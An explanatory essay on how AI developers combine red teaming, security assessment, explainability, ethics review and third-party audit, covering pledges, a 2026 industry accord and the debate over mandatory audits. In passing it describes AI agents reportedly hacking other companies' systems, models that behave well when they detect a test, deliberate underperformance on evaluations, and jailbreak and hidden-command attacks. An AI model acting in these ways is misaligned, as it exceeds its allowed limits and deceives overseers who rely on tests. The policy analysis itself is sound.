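# Red teaming, security assessment, explainable AI, ethics review and third-party audit: how AI developers combine them, and what each contributes and lacks

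## The five measures and how they came to be used together

Companies that build artificial intelligence often describe their work as responsible innovation, and they cite five activities to support that description. In red teaming, they try to make their own models fail or do harm. In a security assessment, they check how well the models, the data and the surrounding computers resist theft and tampering. In explainable AI, their researchers look for the reasons behind a model's outputs. In an ethics review, a committee or office decides whether a project is ethically acceptable. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks what the company claims and does. Developers borrowed all five from other fields at different times.

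### Models, products and the companies behind them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights step by step until the program produces useful output. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them on their own servers and sell access (closed-weight models).

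Customers use a product, which is the model plus the software around it, including standing instructions, filters that block some requests, monitoring, and perhaps a web browser or code editor that the model can operate. Safeguards are the parts of the product meant to prevent harm, including the model's safety training and any limits on who may use it. The same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to draw conclusions about a whole system or company from testing one component in isolation.

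A developer is a company that trains a model or substantially extends what it can do. A deployer uses the model to serve customers or its own staff. OpenAI and Anthropic are both, while a bank that builds its help desk on another company's model is only a deployer. With a major release, the developer usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests it went through and the safeguards around it. The developer writes the card itself, and much of the argument over audits is about how far outsiders should have to trust it.

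### What each measure asks and produces

Red teaming is the search for ways to make a model or product do damage. The testers may be employees, hired specialists such as biologists, or programs that generate attacks automatically. One tester might ask a chatbot for weapon instructions under the pretext of a chemistry lesson; another might hide commands in a web page that the model will read. They usually test an existing model, before its release and sometimes after. They produce a record of failures and the inputs that caused them, which engineers use to retrain the model or adjust the filters. A short list of failures is hard to interpret, because the model may be robust or the testers may have been rushed.

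A security assessment examines whether someone could steal the weights, corrupt the training data or take control of the system. Security engineers, in-house or hired, list what is worth attacking, work out who might attack it and how, and test the defences. They have to start well before release, because unreleased weights are already worth stealing. The assessment produces a ranked list of weaknesses or a certificate of conformity with a standard. In China the term also covers the content-safety test that a developer must complete before a public launch. Security assessment partly overlaps with red teaming. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, two officials of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats red teaming as one component of a wider process of safety and security evaluation.

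Explainable AI studies why a model gave a particular output. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, following the international standards body ISO, defines explainability as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. In some methods, researchers remove or alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes. In interpretability research, they study the numbers a model computes internally between input and output. Researchers at AI developers and universities do most of this work, usually on trained models. The result is an explanation, such as a ranking of the words that influenced an answer or a diagram of internal steps, and someone still has to test whether it is true.

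In an ethics review, a committee or office decides whether to approve a project, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The natural time for a review is before work begins, when refusal is least disruptive, though a company can also hold one before a launch. Ethics review leads directly to a decision, while red teamers, security engineers, interpretability researchers and auditors mostly supply information that somebody else has to act on.

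A third-party audit checks whether the developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures a property of a system or organisation, from verification, which confirms a particular claim. An outside group that measures how well a model writes malicious code is an evaluator. It becomes an auditor when it uses evidence to check the company's statement that the model cannot do serious damage, or the company's own rule about when to withhold a release. The evidence can include test logs, staff interviews and board minutes as well as the model itself. An audit may follow a release or a serious incident, or recur on a schedule, and it ends in a report with a conclusion.

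### Who counts as a third party

The international guideline on auditing, ISO 19011, describes an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for comparing evidence with criteria. *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), gives the conventional division into three types. An organisation conducts a first-party audit when it examines itself for its own purposes, a customer conducts a second-party audit of a supplier, and an independent body with no direct relationship to either conducts a third-party audit.

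Sources disagree on how to classify an audit when a developer hires an outside firm to examine it, which is the most common proposal for AI. According to ANSI, a consultant working on the organisation's behalf can be carrying out a first-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of AI audits in the European Union, counts the developer's contractors as second parties and only bodies with no contract, such as journalists, regulators and civil society groups, as third parties. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms commission and pay independent auditors, and *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) classifies those audits as second-party by the same rule. But *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the human-rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar as an example of a third-party audit, although Facebook itself engaged a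 non-profit organisation to do it.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge this confusion and conclude that who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and what happens to the findings matter more than what the arrangement is called. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "third party" in the broad sense, which includes firms that the developer pays, but urges work on other ways of paying them. Readers who see "third-party audit" in a company's announcement can therefore tell little about the auditor's independence until they know the terms.

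### What responsible innovation means

The idea of responsible innovation came from outside AI companies. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) set out a framework they developed partly alongside a British research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It has four parts. Anticipation means thinking early about how a technology might affect society, including effects that nobody can predict with confidence. Reflexivity means that an institution examines its own assumptions and commitments and recognises the limits of its knowledge. Inclusion means involving people from outside, above all those who will live with the results. Responsiveness is the capacity to change course when any of the other three reveals a reason to.

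The five measures serve these parts very unevenly. They do the most for anticipation, since red teaming and security assessment both consist of imagining an attack or an accident before it happens. But according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current practice tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory requirements or have already caused public controversy.

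Ethics review is the measure that most obviously supports reflexivity. Explainable AI also helps, because a developer that cannot explain its model's answers has at least found a limit to its own knowledge. Third-party auditors can question assumptions that a company's staff no longer notice.

The five measures do least for inclusion. Developers bring outside specialists into red teaming, and some pay members of the public who report flaws, but none of the measures requires a developer to listen to people affected by a product they don't use. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers naturally attend to the police forces that use it, while the neighbourhoods under surveillance may want something quite different.

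Responsiveness depends on what happens after the findings arrive. An ethics committee with the power to refuse can act on its own findings, but a red team can only report them. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) warn that without a process for ranking and fixing problems and checking the fixes, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". A company could therefore carry out all five measures and still fall short of what Stilgoe and his co-authors had in mind.

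### Where the measures came from

Red teaming takes its name from a war game. In the early 19th century the Prussian officer Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed *Kriegsspiel*, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, ran simulations during the Cold War in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001 the US military set up formal red-team units and taught officers to challenge a plan before anyone acted on it.

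Security assessment has some of the same origins. According to Cybercrime Magazine, RAND and government agencies formed "tiger teams" to probe computer systems around the time of the 1970 Ware Report, a founding document of computer security. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run such teams against Multics, an early operating system, and his 1972 report set out a method for breaking in. The government's experts in those years "succeeded in every attempt", according to a historical account quoted by The CyberWire. By the 1980s the National Security Agency had its own red teams testing classified systems.

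Before AI companies adopted and changed red teaming, the military used it to criticise plans, organisations and beliefs that everyone in the group shared. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams concentrate on the model after the company has built it, which is too late to ask whether the product was a good idea. If anyone asks that question, it is during ethics review.

Explainable AI grew out of statistics and machine learning. In a simple regression, such as a formula that predicts income from age and schooling, anyone can see how much each input counts. This can't be read from the billions of weights in a neural network, so researchers devised explanation methods to recover part of it. Ethics review comes from research on people. In 1974 the US Congress made review committees a condition of federal health-research funding, two years after the press revealed that government doctors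 at Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Those committees drew their power from the funding rules, whereas a company decides how much power its own committee has.

The usual model for third-party audit is financial auditing, in which outside accountants check the books of public companies. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them for misconduct. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields from finance to health care and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get confidential information, whereas outsiders who examined AI products had generally struggled to get any.

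### From separate practices to company pledges

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) set out to address this problem. Miles Brundage then worked at OpenAI, and his dozens of co-authors came from other companies, universities and research institutes. They compared the industry with aviation. Passengers trust an aircraft because of the norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, and a manufacturer's publicity would not persuade them. They argued that AI developers should make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough that evidence could support or refute them.

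The paper makes ten recommendations. Four concern institutions: third-party auditing, red teaming, payments to people who report bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about incidents. Three concern software: audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning. The other three concern hardware and computing power, including security features in AI chips.

Some of the recommendations were meant to support others. Interpretability research was to concentrate on supporting risk assessment and auditing. Auditing could serve as a "meta-mechanism", with auditors judging the quality of a developer's red teaming, among other things. A red team would find flaws, interpretability might show what caused them, and an auditor would check whether the developer had looked for them properly and reported them honestly. The paper did not treat this as enough. It said that some important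 claims cannot be verified, and that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

Three years later, in July 2023, seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, accepted eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The first was internal and external red teaming of all major public releases within scope. This testing was to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools and ability to copy itself, and social harms such as discrimination. The companies also promised further research on interpretability. They would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and set up a programme to detect insider threats. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, and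 publish reports that included the results of adversarial testing. The other promises covered information sharing, the labelling of AI-generated sound and images, research on social risks, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. For a second group of companies that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model, so a company well behind the leaders could no longer claim exemption because its next model would be unexceptional. Both versions were to last until regulations on the same matters came into force, and neither carried a penalty. Brundage and colleagues judged in 2026 that compliance with voluntary commitments had been uneven.

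Similar pledges spread quickly. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 16 companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul affirmed red teaming, protection of model weights and rewards for outside reports. They could still withhold information from the public if releasing it would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which gives more detail than the American text on corrupted training data and regular penetration tests.

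| Measure | 2020 proposal | US pledges, 2023 | Chinese pledges, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Run exercises and share methods | Internal and external, for major releases in scope | Expert testing before a release or update |
| Security assessment | Security features in AI chips | Protection of weights; rewards for reports of flaws | Data protection; regular penetration tests |
| Explainable AI | Research to support risk assessment and audit | Further research | Not named |
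| Ethics review | Not among the ten recommendations | Not named | Not named |
| Third-party audit | A task force to study how to run and fund it | Not named, though companies accept external testing | Not named |

Red teaming is the only one of the five measures with a firm place in all three columns. Ethics review has a firm place in none of them, and reached AI companies separately, through their published principles and the teams they hired to apply them. Audit came last. In 2026, six large US developers committed to hiring outside auditors by the end of December.

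People now hold three competing views on combining the five measures. Some think developers should use all five to govern themselves, because they know their models best and can change them fastest. Supporters of mandatory verification reply that a company cannot vouch for itself, and that the law should require outsiders to check its claims. Sceptics doubt both approaches, either because the measures prove too little about how a model will behave, no matter who applies them, or because their burden outweighs their benefits. The three groups disagree about facts, such as whether red teams find the failures that matter and how much an auditor needs to see. They also disagree about authority, particularly who should choose and pay the auditor and who can stop a release when the findings are bad.

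## The case for developers governing themselves with all five measures

The company that trains a new model has it for weeks or months before any customer can use it. During that time, only the company's staff can test it freely, retrain it, add a filter or call off the launch. Supporters of self-governance base their case on this early access and control. They include the large American developers and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety practices. Chinese supporters include the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) and CAICT, a state research academy that works closely with it. The US president has also supported self-governance since September 2026.

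### Knowledge, speed, secrecy and overlap

After a lunch with AI executives on 29 September 2026, President Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). This is a serious argument, because a good test often depends on knowing how the developer built the model, and sometimes on being able to rebuild it.

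Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well the model could plan and run a covert campaign to influence public opinion. An ordinary copy may refuse such work, and a refusal reveals little about ability, so Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Outsiders can't make such a variant of a closed-weight model and have to ask the developer for one. This is a strong reason for developers to do the testing themselves, but a weaker one for keeping others out, since a company can give outsiders the access its staff have, as some now do with embedded evaluators.

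The argument from speed has better evidence. Anthropic (2026) publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. The first appeared in September 2023, and in 2026 three new versions took effect within ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. Legislatures rarely amend a statute that often. Duball reported a similar point about Congress from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who said that technical progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

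But a company that can tighten a rule in a month can loosen it just as quickly. Between consecutive risk reports in 2026, Anthropic revised two of the thresholds against which it judges its models, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. It publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version of the policy, so readers can see what changed, but nobody outside the company has to agree to the changes.

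Supporters also argue that self-governance limits who sees dangerous information. A red team's full report contains working attacks, and a full security assessment shows where the weights are and what guards them, so each additional reader adds to the risk of a leak. As a compromise, member companies of the Frontier Model Forum share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another without publishing it. The argument is persuasive for withholding the details of an attack but much weaker for withholding the results, because a company can report how many attacks succeeded without explaining how to repeat them.

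The case for using all five measures together is that one can catch a flaw that another misses. If each measure misses 40 per cent of dangerous flaws and the misses are unrelated, the chance that a flaw gets past all five is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 100. That is better than a single check that misses 5 per cent. The calculation fails if the same thing defeats several checks. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass the red team, the outside evaluator and the company's own monitors, and the chance of missing the flaw would stay much closer to 40 per cent.

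Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this layered reasoning to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of doing harm covertly, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without the company knowing. If such misalignment did exist, it argues, its defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Those defences include monitoring how its own staff use the models, protecting the weights, training and testing on isolated computers, and reviewing changes to code. The company also had Claude review the assessment.

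Anthropic openly lists ways the layers might fail together. For example, models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow, and evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks. Any of these would weaken more than one of its arguments.

This case assumes that developers want to find problems, and supporters say they have every reason to. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Developers also face legal risk. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI faces a class action over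 an incident in which one of its AI agents, a model that carries out tasks by itself, hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). No regulator had ordered the halt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Supporters think self-governance should work this way, with the people who know most about a model acting on what they know before anyone else could.

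### One release from testing to launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, a week before the lunch at the White House. The release is a fair test of self-governance, because Anthropic publishes a lot about its models and had just publicly called on the industry to slow down.

Before the launch, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in its August risk report, and it kept that rating in the card for Opus 5.5. The company had raised the rating from "very low" after disclosing incidents, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September.

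Anthropic's staff then measured the dangerous abilities of the new model, Opus 5.5, against the company's own thresholds. In biology and chemistry, the lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with making known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model had several of the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and they limited its ability to stand in for scarce human experts. Because of this finding, the company launched the model with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

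A second threshold concerned AI research, because of fears that models will speed up the development of their successors beyond anyone's control. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5.1 but was far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every test in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack.

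Results were mixed on other tests, which measured what the model would agree to do. It behaved better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. It gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often, mainly when users asked about illegal drugs. When testers ran it as an agent, without the extra safeguards that customers' copies have, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often.

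That last result supports the case for self-governance in one respect, because Anthropic found an unflattering fact about its own product and published it on launch day. The company released the model anyway, relying on safeguards it had left out of the test. That may well have been reasonable, since a filter can stop what a model would otherwise do, but readers of the card must largely trust that the filters are adequate.

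*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores to date on Anthropic's largest test of behaviour, an "automated behavioral audit" that places Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond the limits it was given. Despite its name, the audit is an internal test, much closer to red teaming than to a third-party audit.

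Anthropic reports on security assessment in both the card and the August risk report. The card describes how well the model and its safeguards resisted manipulation. Testers looked for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and found no evidence of one they would rate as critical. Because of the model's abilities, the company set its filters to block more than strictly necessary for now, accepting that they would also stop some innocent requests. The risk report covers the protection of the weights and of Anthropic's own computers, and describes a review held before staff begin using a new model.

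Anthropic named two external evaluators that assessed Opus 5.5 before launch, Frontier Design and METR. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR (2026) wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It worked unpaid and had ten business days of access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Its five tasks included a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic reported that the external test results were consistent with its own conclusion on AI research.

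METR's account of the terms is as informative as the result. METR staff drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and gave no view in the summary on the model's alignment. METR's work was an evaluation rather than an audit under the distinction that Brundage and colleagues draw.

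Explainable AI and ethics review are harder to find in this sequence. The ability and refusal results above all measure behaviour, and Anthropic could have obtained them without knowing why the model acted as it did. The thresholds also don't answer the questions an ethics committee would have. A model can fall well short of CB-2 and still be bad for some of its users, or for people whom its users want to track.

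Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests, judged the results, chose the safeguards, made the release decision and set the date. Supporters of self-governance would see nothing wrong with that, and would point out that the public learned far more than a government inspector with ten days and five tasks would have.

### The September accord and its deadlines

A week later, six companies agreed to something that looks like a general version of this process. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, conceived and drafted it, according to press reports collected in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came out of a conversation with Speaker Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. After speaking to Huang, who helped gather support, Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the lunch on 29 September. The industry thus wrote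 the rules for governing itself, with some help from administration officials.

Trump posted the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's preferred term for AI, but its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has fewer than 400 words (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Zuckerberg and Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

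Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. These controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking other systems. The second is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and any problems get fixed. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that oversees all of this and receives all the reports.

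The text had no dates, but on 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, the news site that broke the story, which described the accord as nonbinding. The White House published the commitments that evening, and Stan (2026) describes them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

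| Layer | Promise of September 2026 | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor abilities and alignment; prevent unintended hacking | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that controls work and problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether controls work as intended | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
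| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place, so an auditor who started at once might have no finished standard to audit against. There is also no deadline for finishing the audit.

The audit is also limited because the auditor judges only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A filter designed to catch half of all dangerous requests would pass if it caught half. Even so, the audit goes further than METR's work on Opus 5.5, which measured the model's abilities but did not assess Anthropic's controls.

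The accord covers the five activities that developers usually cite unevenly. It gives audit its own layer, whereas the American pledges of 2023 did not name audit. Red teaming and security assessment fit under the first layer, because a company can't monitor a model's ability to hack without testing it. The four points do not mention ethics review or explainable AI.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. He suggested that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The Biden administration was firmer in 2023, when the White House described that year's voluntary commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". No such federal obligations followed, and the 2026 accord again relies on promises.

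Advocates of light regulation welcomed the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. According to the same report, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. That makes the accord easy to carry out but its effect hard to judge.

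### The Chinese version

Chinese developers make similar promises, but they must also pass a security test before launching a chatbot to the public, and the state has rules on ethics review. AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* therefore supplement legal requirements, whereas American pledges have mostly been a substitute for them.

Besides testing their models and protecting data, signatories promise to set up teams responsible for safety, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on the risks of advanced AI. By July 2025, the number of signatories had grown to 22, and 18 companies had disclosed something about how they were carrying out the commitments.

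Those disclosures address a weakness of the American approach. If a company signs a pledge at the White House and then reports nothing, none of its peers asks it for a report. An industry alliance can collect reports from all its members and see which have sent none. It can also turn the better companies' practices into guidance for the rest, which suits a country where officials often let industry try out a practice before making it a standard. But the alliance works closely with the state, and its members need the state's permission to operate, so their good behaviour under a voluntary pledge is poor evidence of how companies would behave if nothing but the pledge constrained them.

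### Whether companies keep their promises

The main objection to all of these arrangements is that companies do not keep their pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight 2023 commitments into 30 indicators and scored the 16 companies that had accepted them on their public disclosures. On average, the companies earned little more than half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The average score for the security of model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

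Developers have a good answer to part of this. The study measures disclosure, and a company that scores zero for weight security may still guard its weights well, saying little because a description of the defences would help a thief. Still, five companies disclosed enough to score above zero, so complete silence was a choice. The answer also works much less well for a promise such as publishing the results of adversarial tests, because that is a promise to disclose.

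The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stricter control of AI, produces a broader measure called the AI Safety Index, for which it gathers evidence on each company and asks a panel of independent experts to grade it. In the July 2025 edition, the panel graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people.

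These grades are expert opinion, and the institute that commissions them has a position to defend. The index also rewards public self-governance, which matters less in a country with compulsory rules, as the institute acknowledged when discussing the Chinese results. A developer could fairly object that a C+ depends on what the graders think an A requires. The differences between companies are harder to explain away. Within the United States alone, companies that face the same competition and the same science ranged from a C+ to a D, which suggests that the weaker ones could have done more.

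Events in 2026 strengthened the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. According to Duball, The New York Times found that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. It also found that executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The people who knew most about the risk spoke up, but their knowledge did not inform the decision. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

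Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned "so much faith in self-policing" for this reason, and warned that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improve. Supporters answer that the same companies disclosed the incidents, that OpenAI has since shown it will halt a launch, and that the new accord fixes the worst faults in the old pledges. It requires each company to have named bodies with particular duties in place by set dates. Zuckerberg called it a start and said the companies did not mean it to be the only thing they would ever do.

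The accord is less helpful to anyone who wants to repeat the work of Wang and her colleagues, who could score only what companies made public. The new auditors will report to a committee of each company's own board, so outsiders checking in 2027 whether the six signatories kept their word may again have to rely on what each company chooses to publish.

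## The case for outside verification required by law

Supporters of mandatory verification want the law to require large developers to open their systems and records to independent examiners, so that companies don't choose what outsiders learn. They also want developers to have to publish at least the conclusions. Most supporters accept that developers know their own models best, but object that outsiders can't tell a company that tests carefully from one that only describes its testing well.

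### Why publishing more is not enough

Brundage and colleagues agree with developers that many important facts should stay secret, so they reject the idea that companies should publish everything. Some systems never reach the public, because developers use them only in-house or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. Public evidence may also become less useful over time. When several models work together on a hard problem, the final answer reveals little about how they reached it, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test.

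Other industries deal with this by letting a small team of outsiders read the private records under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion that everyone else can use. Companies already open their most sensitive files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired penetration testers under such agreements.

All four of the developer's own measures need outside verification. An auditor can check the logs to see whether a red team that reported few failures had enough time to find more. A company can't publish a list of its security weaknesses, so the public sees a certificate at most. Independent researchers with access to a model's internal computations can try to reproduce the developer's explanation of its behaviour. An auditor can read an ethics committee's minutes to see whether it has ever refused anything. An auditor could also have repeated Anthropic's test of how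 Claude Opus 5.5 handles malicious requests, this time with the customers' safeguards switched on.

Brundage and colleagues also point to the record of industries that checked their own work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after regulators had let the manufacturer certify much of the aircraft itself and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after one preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937. In the 1920s, by contrast, aviation leaders themselves asked for federal safety rules because they thought aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without them.

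These examples are somewhat selective, since people remember the industries that had disasters. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester, built a successful business on voluntary certification, which manufacturers paid for because buyers avoided uncertified goods. Voluntary certification would work less well for AI, because many of the possible victims, such as a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack, never bought the product.

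There is some direct evidence that outside testing of AI is useful. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But the developers had agreed to those tests, so the results are better evidence that outside testing helps than that the law needs to require it.

When outside assessment is voluntary, developers can influence its timing, scope and publication, and most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer. A careful company that pays for a thorough audit also takes on an expense that a careless rival avoids while making similar claims in its advertising. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation, though they would also use insurance and government purchasing to encourage it. A legal duty is the surest way to include a company that does not want to take part, and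 such a company may need an audit most.

### Private auditors or regulation first

People who want the law to require outside verification disagree about who should do it. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, commercial and non-profit, working under public standards. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and can't easily keep pace with new kinds of model. They also think it unwise to concentrate so much power over AI in one institution.

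Recent events in Washington support that last point. The government's main evaluator of AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator in that position might go easy on a company the president favours, or be hard on one he dislikes.

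Others, including Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, want regulation and liability first and distrust any audit that the developer pays for. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen made a related demand. They asked Congress to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards, and wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also wanted audits, provided these were compulsory and independent.

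This group has good reason to worry, given the history of accounting. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in AI, which has so few frontier developers that losing one client might ruin a specialist audit firm.

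Liability means that a company pays for the harm its product causes. Its appeal is that legislators don't have to know which tests work, because a company that expects to pay has its own reason to find out. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would combine a duty of care, which obliges AI firms to take reasonable steps against harm, with government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Florida has gone further against OpenAI by trying to bar it from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

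But liability works only after somebody has been harmed and can trace the harm to a model, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed anything a company is able to pay. Liability and audits also affect each other. Brundage and colleagues list as an advantage that a company could use an audit in court to show that it took reasonable care. A critic of developer-funded audits would object that a weak audit might then protect a negligent company from its victims' claims.

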